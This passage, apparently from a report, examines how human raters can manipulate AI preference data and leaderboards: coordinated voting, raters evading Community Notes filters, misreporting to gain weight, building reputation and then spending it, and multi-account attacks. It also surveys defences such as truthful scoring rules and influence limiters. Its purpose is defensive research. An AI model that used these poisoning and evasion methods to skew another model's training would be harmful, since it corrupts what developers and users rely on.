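Voters may also manipulate rankings deliberately. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from simulations that about a thousand votes could change a leading model's ranking if the site had no defences. Arena had defences and said at the time that it knew of no real attempts. The paper found that attackers could evade a test of voting patterns by voting normally on most comparisons. It therefore recommends measures that make each vote harder to fake, such as logins and limits on votes per account. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven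 LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking but sets no rules for screening voters.

### How Community Notes scores its raters

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes' helpfulness. The program, called Community Notes, has to decide which notes to publish even though its raters often disagree about politics. Its software models each rating as

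overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for praise from people who share a note's politics. A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

The program then scores the raters. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's score is

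(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of the rater's valid ratings on notes that the software eventually classed as helpful or unhelpful, s is how many of those ratings matched the final verdict, and h is the number of notes the rater called helpful that other raters strongly identified as harassment or abuse. For recent notes, a rating is generally valid only if the rater submits it within 48 hours and before the note first receives a verdict, so raters can't improve their scores by copying known results.

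A rater with 24 matches out of 30 scores 0.80, and one rating in favour of an abusive note cuts this to 0.47. The software calculates the notes' scores a second time after removing, rather than down-weighting, raters who have made fewer than ten ratings, score below 0.66, or fail some conditions on any notes they have written.

The formula doesn't adjust for short records, and one valid rating is enough to produce a score. With three valid ratings, a rater who matches half the time by guessing has a 50% chance of passing, and one who normally matches 80% of the time has a 10% chance of failing. With 30 valid ratings, those chances fall to about 5% and 3%.

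A more serious weakness is that raters help create the verdicts that determine their scores. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the program's published code on simulated ratings. The filter removed most bad raters when they were fairly rare. But when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the verdicts so far that the filter no longer identified them as bad raters, and none of the truly helpful notes were published. Raters who targeted only notes with one political slant could suppress nearly all of those notes once they made up 5% to 19% of all raters, depending on how polarized the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

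These thresholds come from simulations in which bad raters recognize the notes that deserve publication. Nobody knows how many such raters there are on X. Even with no bad raters, the software left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the baseline simulation, so manipulation isn't the only reason it fails.

### Testing weights without ground truth

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving each rater a weight based on how closely their ratings follow the notes' estimated helpfulness, after allowing for leniency and politics. The weight is

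(A + λ) / (B + λ)

or zero if this is negative. A measures how well the rater's adjusted ratings track helpfulness, B measures how much evidence the notes they rated provide, and λ controls the pull towards a normal weight of 1. A newcomer has a weight of 1. Someone who rates at random has an A near zero, so their weight falls as B grows. The method never inverts anyone.

The test used 45 million ratings that 412,381 people made in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. There was no agreed list of good notes, so the test used checks that developers could also apply to preference labels.

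One check is to plant bad raters in the data. Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of 1,000 real raters with simulated ones that contained no information about quality. A third of these raters voted according to politics alone, a third voted at random, and a third always clicked "helpful". The planted raters received an average weight of 0.48, compared with 1.00 for the others, and a randomly chosen honest rater outranked a planted one 96% of the time. The method therefore ranked raters well, but the planted raters still kept almost half the normal influence. Reducing λ would lower their weights but also make honest raters' weights depend more on luck.

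Planting raters takes little effort, but it tests only the kinds of bad rater the developer has thought of. For preference labels, the planted raters should include some who copy a language model, always choose the longer response or misreport on a single topic. In a separate test, Goyal and colleagues had raters with genuine histories attack selected notes together. The new weights reduced the resulting error in those notes' scores by only 8% to 39%, because the attackers had gained their influence through genuine ratings. The developer can also include some specialists whose work it has checked, to see whether disagreeing with the majority lowers their weights.

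Another check is whether the estimates are stable. Goyal and colleagues randomly split each rater's ratings into two halves and estimated how closely each half tracked helpfulness. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for those with at least 500. A low correlation suggests that the weights reflect luck and should be pulled more strongly towards the average. A high correlation doesn't prove that a rater is informed, and neither does consistency on repeated items.

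The developer can check whether the weights improve the answers by auditing the items where weighting changes the result. Suppose weighted and unweighted votes differ on 600 of 10,000 comparisons. An expert checks 100 of the 600 and agrees with the weighted answer on 65 and the unweighted one on 35. If the expert is right, weighting corrects about 390 of the 600 and spoils about 210, a net gain of 180 items, or 1.8 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the gain is likely between about 0.7 and 2.9 points. An audit of randomly chosen comparisons would need to cover nearly 1,700 to include 100 disputed ones. If every item has only one label, the developer can instead train reward models with and without the weights and audit new pairs on which the models disagree.

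### Checking who loses influence

Weights can improve average accuracy but still reduce a particular group's influence. The developer can check this by comparing each group's share of the total weight with its share of the labels. If a group supplies 40% of the labels with an average weight of 0.7, and everyone else's average is 1, the group's share of the total weight is only 32%. Goyal and colleagues found little difference between the two political sides, whose average weights were 0.98 and 1.01. More extreme raters had only slightly lower weights.

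*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting raters by how predictable they are, to protect minorities. The method estimates each rater's usual leniency and political leaning, predicts their ratings, and gives more weight to people whose actual ratings stay close to the predictions. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can therefore keep their influence. The method also predicted unseen ratings better than the deployed algorithm.

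Goyal and colleagues object that predictable raters needn't be informed. Someone who always votes along party lines is easy to predict, and so is someone who calls every note helpful. When they weighted raters by predictability, the most politically extreme raters received the highest weights. They tested their own version, not the exact algorithm Alimohammadi and colleagues propose, but the problem applies to any method that rewards predictability without checking why a rater is predictable. Better predictions of unseen ratings don't show that the method has found informed raters, because party-line votes are easy to predict too.

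When a group loses influence on factual items, auditing cases where the groups disagree can show whether the lower weights reflect mistakes. On questions of value, Coyne points out that a developer may instead have reason to weight people by group. In the example above, dividing the smaller group's weights by 0.7 restores its 40% share. Reliability then affects only how much the group's members count relative to one another.

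### What model developers disclose

Model developers have published less about how they evaluate individual raters. OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT in 2022 mainly before they started work. Rejecting a good applicant by mistake does less harm than dismissing an experienced rater, so a developer can reasonably use a less accurate test at that stage. Anthropic didn't filter its raters by agreement that year, so it probably kept more careless labels.

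Some later disclosures are about labels, such as how NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer3, or about how raters worked. The human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it. They could also consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final judgment themselves.

Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. Buyers expect to discard more of a vendor's early batches, while both sides are still refining the instructions. A rater's score from those weeks may therefore reflect unclear instructions, so the developer should recalculate it once the instructions are settled.

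Lambert also reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal or financial action. A developer that wants to weight raters needs a contract that requires a permanent, anonymous identifier for each one. Without identifiers, the developer can discard suspicious labels but can't keep a record of who supplied them.

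## How raters respond to being down-weighted

Raters who know a developer scores them may change their answers, avoid some items or leave. Most raters want pay and further work, so they have a reason to give whatever answers raise their scores. A few want the trained model to behave in a particular way. They value a high score mainly because it gives their labels more weight, and they may accept lower pay for that influence.

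### The pull towards the majority

Suppose an informed rater knows that response B is better but expects 70% of other raters to choose A. If the developer scores raters by how often they agree with a randomly chosen peer, the rater can expect to match 70% of the time by falsely choosing A, but only 30% of the time by honestly choosing B.

The temptation remains when such items are a minority. Suppose 70% of raters choose the wrong answer on a fifth of items, and 80% choose the correct answer on the rest. A rater who is always right and always honest agrees with peers on 70% of items. A rater who instead gives the popular answer on the misjudged fifth agrees on 78%. If the developer offers further work only to people above 75%, it keeps the second rater, who mislabels the items that needed an expert.

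Scoring raters with the Dawid-Skene model instead of by raw agreement doesn't remove their incentive to agree with the majority. Hao and Duan (2026) prove this in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* with a counterexample in which everyone else gives the same answer. For example, suppose five raters label an item, the model initially treats each as 70% accurate, and four of them choose A. If the fifth also chooses A, the model puts the probability of A at 98.6%, and the fifth rater gets credit for 0.986 of a correct answer. If the fifth chooses B, the probability of A is still 92.7%, and the rater gets only 0.073. An honest expert does better when other experts label the same items, because they will dissent together. Peer-prediction payments can also weaken the incentive to follow the majority, and known-answer questions that the crowd tends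 to get wrong can reverse it.

People respond to incentives of this kind. In the game with M&M's and gummy bears, many groups settled on a single claim when that paid best. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) cites the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may announce a 5% chance of rain as 25% because the public dislikes unexpected rain. Neither example involves preference labels, and raters who can't see the scoring formula or other people's answers may conform less.

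### Rejected work and who leaves

*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed comments that 391 people in the United States made about Mechanical Turk's terms for workers. Of 1,092 comments, 437 dealt with rejected work. Clients could refuse to pay without giving a reason, and each rejection damaged the worker's record, which affected what work they could get later. The commenters accepted that careless work deserves rejection, but objected to losing pay through clients' mistakes, such as a form that submitted itself when someone pressed the return key, or being rejected for skipping a survey section that didn't exist.

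Workers protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar clients, warning one another about bad ones, and choosing tasks with clear criteria. Difficult preference items rarely have clear criteria, so raters who want to protect their records have a reason to avoid them. Suppose a specialist is right on 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones. Their accuracy is 82.5% if they take equal numbers of each and 95% if they skip the hard ones. The developer can prevent this by assigning items itself or by adjusting scores for difficulty.

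*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed raters on the same site and found similar frustration with unexplained rejections. Raters preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high but uncertain pay. They considered some quality controls, such as minimum response times, biased and largely ineffective. They also said they often lied on demographic questions, so a rater's stated profession may be an unreliable guide to expertise.

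Unfair rejections can drive away careful raters while careless ones stay. Suppose a developer pays $1 for each label it accepts. A careful rater takes three minutes per label and could earn $20 an hour, while someone who clicks at random takes one minute and could earn $60. The developer rejects 10% of the careful rater's labels by mistake and half of the guesser's, so their hourly earnings fall to $18 and $30. If both could earn $19 elsewhere, the careful rater leaves and the guesser stays, even though the developer correctly judged the guesser to be worse. Raters who want to influence the model have even less reason to leave, because pay matters less to them.

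*Boomerang* (2019) calls crowdsourcing sites "markets for lemons", meaning markets in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. People's approval rates on Mechanical Turk were often above 97% whatever the quality of their work, and clients offered lower wages to offset the risk of poor results. Low wages can also drive raters away, most likely those with better options, who may include the best-informed. These sources describe complaints and pressures, but none measured which raters actually quit. Specialists contracted through a vendor may also behave differently from people who choose tasks one at a time on a public site.

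McInnis and colleagues suggest returning rejected work for repair, notifying both sides when a task is broken, and creating a way to settle disputes collectively. Explanations help honest raters but can also teach dishonest ones how to pass. Christiano (2016) notes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems rely on secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about users. A developer can compromise by explaining the answers to expert-reviewed items without revealing how it calculates scores.

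A developer can lower a rater's weight without telling them or changing their pay. The rater then has no new reason to conform or quit, but the developer keeps paying full price for labels it barely uses.

### Error measures that reward honesty

For raters who want influence, weight is itself a reward. Roughgarden and Schrijvers asked when such raters will report their true beliefs. In their model, each rater reports a probability, and the developer learns the outcome and then cuts each rater's weight according to the size of their error. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that response A is better. The table shows the errors this rater should expect from different reports.

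| Reported probability of A | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A rater scored by absolute error does best by claiming to be certain, whereas honest reporting is best under squared error. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' example, one expert gives an event a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen. Together their beliefs clearly favour the event, but under absolute error the first expert reports 0%, so the developer sees a tie.

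When raters misreport to protect their weights, the damage can be measured by regret, which is the developer's total error minus that of the rater who turns out to have been the best. If raters are honest, standard algorithms can guarantee that the average regret shrinks to zero, but no natural algorithm can guarantee this if raters care about their weights and the developer judges its own predictions by absolute error.

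Raters have less room to exaggerate when they can only click A or B, since a rater who thinks A is 60% likely to be better would click A under either rule. Exaggeration becomes a problem again when the form offers choices such as "slightly better" and "much better".

Weights that change in steps can also reward exaggeration. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a rater gets a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 60% and reports that can expect a weight of 0.3. Reporting 80% doubles this to 0.6.

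### Updating weights with squared error

In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan apply squared error to preference labels. Raters report probabilities for a batch of response pairs, and the developer trains on the weighted average. Once it learns which responses customers preferred, it sets

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α controls how quickly the weights change. With α = 0.1, a rater whose average squared error is 0.10 ends up with nearly five times the weight of one whose error is 0.25 after 100 updates.

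Hao and Duan prove that honest reports maximize a rater's expected total weight over time. With N raters and T updates, they also prove that total regret is at most

3√(T ln N / 2)

This bound is weak over short periods. With 100 raters and 100 weekly updates, it allows an average regret of 0.46 per update, even though always reporting 50% would produce a squared error of only 0.25. After 10,000 updates, the bound falls to 0.046. Updating after every item instead of weekly would reach 10,000 updates sooner.

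Actual performance can be much better than the bound. In a five-rater simulation in the 2026 paper, the best rater's share of the weight rose above 90% within 500 updates. The test was easy because the best rater's reports were within 0.1 of the correct answer, while everyone else's were off by at least 0.45.

The method depends on the developer learning the correct answer later. If the developer uses the majority's verdict or customers' preferences instead, the same formula rewards raters for matching those. For example, when customers' preferences are used, a nurse who knows that response B is safe but expects 70% of customers to prefer a dangerous response A earns the most weight by reporting a 30% probability for B.

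The 2026 paper extends the method to recorded answers that are sometimes wrong at random. If 10% of them are wrong, a rater who is certain of A does best by reporting 90%. The guarantee on average regret worsens by up to 0.2, most of the 0.25 that someone would lose by always reporting 50%. The result doesn't cover systematic errors, such as the customers' mistake about the safe response.

Newcomers can catch up under this rule. If an established rater has ten times a newcomer's weight but the newcomer's average squared error is 0.1 lower, the newcomer should overtake within about 460 updates when α is 0.05.

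Hao and Duan also used their method to fine-tune GPT-2, a small, old language model, to judge whether radio channels were busy. The method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the other methods they tested. But radio receivers supplied the beliefs, and the correct answers became available afterwards. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how people would respond or how the method would work on matters of taste.

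### Total weight and relative influence

The honesty proof assumes that raters want to maximize their own absolute weight. In practice, a rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight. Doubling everyone's weight changes no one's influence, and a rater can gain influence when others lose weight.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that a squared-error update can reward dishonesty when raters want a larger share of the total weight. Suppose one rater believes an event has a 50% chance and everyone else reports 0%. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the first rater keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The rater therefore gains by reporting more than 50%, even though this loses more weight if the event doesn't happen. With 100 raters and an update size α of 0.1, the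 best report is about 53%. The distortion shrinks as α does, so a developer that makes small updates may reasonably tolerate it.

Hao and Duan prove that the exponential weights of the Weighted Majority algorithm, also known as Hedge, can reward dishonesty too. With squared error, a rater who believes an event is 90% likely does best by reporting 91% when the learning rate is 0.1, and 96% when it is 1. According to *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024), raters can gain from misreporting even when they care only about their total weight.

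Freeman and colleagues solve the problem for raters who think one round ahead. Their rule is

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − average error))

where η sets the size of the step and the average counts each rater in proportion to their share. Suppose three raters have equal shares and squared errors of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.49, so the average is 0.26. With η = 0.5, their new shares are 37.0%, 33.5% and 29.5%. The shares always add up to 100%, so the developer never has to rescale them. A rater's expected share then depends on their error in a straight line, and honesty minimizes expected squared error.

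In effect, raters bet a fraction of their influence against one another. *On the price of exact truthfulness* shows that, within a broad class of rules that update raters' shares of influence directly, only rules that work like such bets make honest reporting a rater's best strategy.

Freeman and colleagues' rule has a total regret of at most 2√(T ln N). On forecasts from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, it performed almost as well as a standard algorithm that can reward dishonesty. The forecasters weren't competing for weight under either rule, so this test measured accuracy but not changes in behaviour.

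Raters who plan further ahead can still have reasons to misreport under this rule. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method that keeps them honest while average regret shrinks to zero. For each past question, the method picks one rater at random and gives that rater a penalty point with a probability between 50% and 75%, depending on the size of their error. The developer then follows the rater with the fewest points. Honesty minimizes a rater's chance of a point on every question, so it is the best policy however far ahead the rater plans.

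The guarantee requires raters to regard the questions as independent, and the developer still has to learn every outcome. It also comes with some loss of accuracy. The regret bound grows roughly with √(TN) instead of √(T ln N), so with 100 raters it is about five times as large, ignoring constants and slower-growing terms.

Learning is slower still when only one rater answers each question, as is common with preference labels. For this case, Komiyama and colleagues give a version whose regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), and they suspect that no method that keeps raters honest can do better. Hao and Duan (2026) report regret that grows only as √T, but they again assume that raters care about total weight rather than their share.

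### Raters who want to change the model

All these methods assume that raters want influence in general. But a rater who wants the model to favour one company, for example, would accept less weight on other topics to achieve that. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care only about the model that results. It calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The setup has no correct answers, and the developer wants to maximize the raters' average satisfaction.

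In one example, a rater gains by faking a dislike. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 1/2 for both, while Response B scores 3/4 for detail and 0 for warmth.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first rater | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.50 | 0.75 |

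If the raters label honestly, the developer trains the model to produce A. If the first rater instead labels as if they dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A appears worthless to them, and the developer chooses B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50.

A single rater can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each prefer A by one point, while an eleventh prefers B very slightly. B also contains a bulleted list, which none of the raters value. If the eleventh rater pretends to value lists at eleven points, B wins, and almost all the value is lost. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a construction like this can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

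The attack works only because the ten honest raters have weak preferences. The model limits how strongly anyone can appear to care, so one rater could not outweigh ten who cared equally strongly. The attacked method also estimates a separate reward function for each rater and adds them up. Standard training instead pools everyone's labels, which further limits each rater's influence because each supplies only some of the labels. But Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooling resembles the Borda count, a voting system that awards points by rank, and that it can also give raters reasons to misreport.

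### Why complete protection is costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can produce a result k times worse than the best available. With ten raters, that could mean only a tenth of the achievable satisfaction. The proof turns training into an election:

1. Treat each possible response as a candidate and each rater as a voter. A voter gets a value of 1 from their favourite, almost 1 from their second choice, and almost 0 from every other candidate.
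2. Let the training method choose the winner. If raters can't gain by misreporting to the method, voters can't gain by misreporting in the election.
3. Apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. It says that if at least three candidates can win and voters never gain by lying, one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins.
4. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite provides a total value of about 1, while the second choice would provide almost k.

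A method could avoid a dictator by only choosing between two fixed candidates, but both might be worthless to everybody. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either, because strategyproof random rules are lotteries over dictators and such two-candidate rules. If each of k voters has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, a randomly chosen dictator again produces a total value of about 1 when almost k was possible.

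The theorem describes the worst case, and the loss is much smaller when raters want similar things. It also requires at least three possible outcomes. With only two, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Each preference label compares just two responses, but the trained model can produce many, so the theorem still applies to the whole process.

### A compromise based on medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under extra conditions. It describes each response by a list of features, such as detail and warmth, and works as follows:

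1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature, along with a margin of error.
2. Take the median value of each feature across raters.
3. Train the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

The median limits exaggeration. If five raters value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3. The last rater could claim a value of 100 without changing the median. Claiming a value below 3 would lower the median, which is the opposite of what this rater wants.

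The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- A rater's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features.
- The model must be able to raise or lower each feature independently. Detail and brevity, for example, would break this condition.
- Each rater's labels must cover the full range of ways the model might behave. In ordinary preference training, it is enough to cover the best behaviour, but here a false report could push the model anywhere.
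- There must be many raters and many more labels. With d features, k raters and n labels per rater, the loss is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), apart from slower-growing terms and factors that depend on coverage.

With 10 features, 100 raters and the unknown constants set to 1, the first term is 0.32. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take ten million labels per rater. The formula is an upper bound, so the number actually needed may be far lower, but it provides no guarantee for datasets of ordinary size.

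Using the median can also hide a minority's strong preferences. If 30 out of 100 raters care greatly about a feature and the rest don't care at all, its median value is zero. The method therefore approaches the best average outcome only if the median rater's values are close to the average.

When a correct answer exists, the median has the further drawback of giving the best-informed rater no more say than anyone else, and Hao and Duan prove that its average regret may never shrink. Their 2024 paper also concludes that the median doesn't ensure honest reporting, because raters in their model want the developer to select their own report. This is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' conclusion, because raters in their model want the AI model to match their preferences.

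### Reputation built to be spent

An attacker can label honestly for months to gain a high weight, then misreport on the few items that matter to them. Average accuracy is slow to reflect this. If a rater is right on 900 of 1,000 items and then gives 50 false answers, their accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, and they keep about four fifths of their weight in the optimal vote.

The influence limiter, an algorithm from 2007, was designed to counter this kind of attack in systems that recommend things such as books or films. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a later summary by its inventors, Resnick and Sami, describes how it works. For each rating, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction of what the user would like. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate.

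Before accepting a new rating, the system limits its effect so that the harm it could do is no greater than

(the rater's total contribution so far) + c/n

where c is the total damage the system will tolerate and n is the number of fake accounts it should withstand. A rater who has reduced the total error by 0.5 can later increase it by at most 0.5 plus this small allowance. Attackers can therefore spend a reputation, but they must first do almost as much good as they later do harm.

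For preference labels, suppose the system measures squared error, c is 1, n is 1,000, and every prediction starts at 50%. A newcomer's allowance is 0.001, so their first label can move the prediction only to about 50.1%. If the label is correct, the allowance roughly doubles. After nine correct labels in a row, the rater could move a prediction beyond 70%.

Raters earn credit only for improving the current prediction. A rater who repeats what earlier raters established gains almost nothing, so copying is a poor way to build influence.

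### Attackers with many accounts

The allowance c/n also limits what an attacker can achieve by opening new accounts. Each account can do at most c/n more harm than good, so n accounts can do at most c in total. This limit holds regardless of what share of raters is honest, whereas Community Notes' filter stopped working in simulations once bad raters were common enough.

The price is that the system ignores some good information from every honest newcomer. Resnick and Sami prove that the amount lost per rater, added up over all their ratings, is at most of order

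log(n/c)

With c = 1, raising n from a thousand to a million only doubles this loss. They also prove that any equally robust system must lose about this much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from someone guessing at random.

The loss grows without limit as the number of accounts, n, increases. A system that could withstand unlimited accounts would have to ignore everyone, so the developer also needs identity checks or minimum workloads to make accounts hard to obtain. Limiting accounts is easier with paid raters than with anonymous visitors, because the developer or its vendor has to know whom to pay.

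*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol with a similar goal for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss per user doesn't rise with the number of users. The protocol protects every group of honest users at once, even when groups have incompatible tastes. A developer would have to adapt it before using it on preference labels.

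One weakness of the influence limiter is that it needs the user's later rating, as Hao and Duan's method needs the correct answer. It also counts only the immediate change in a prediction, so an attacker might still cause harm by misleading the system about later items. And it treats equal errors as equally harmful, so an attacker could earn credit on hundreds of harmless questions about films and use it on one about drug doses. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a separate allowance for each subject, but honest raters would then have to prove themselves in each one.
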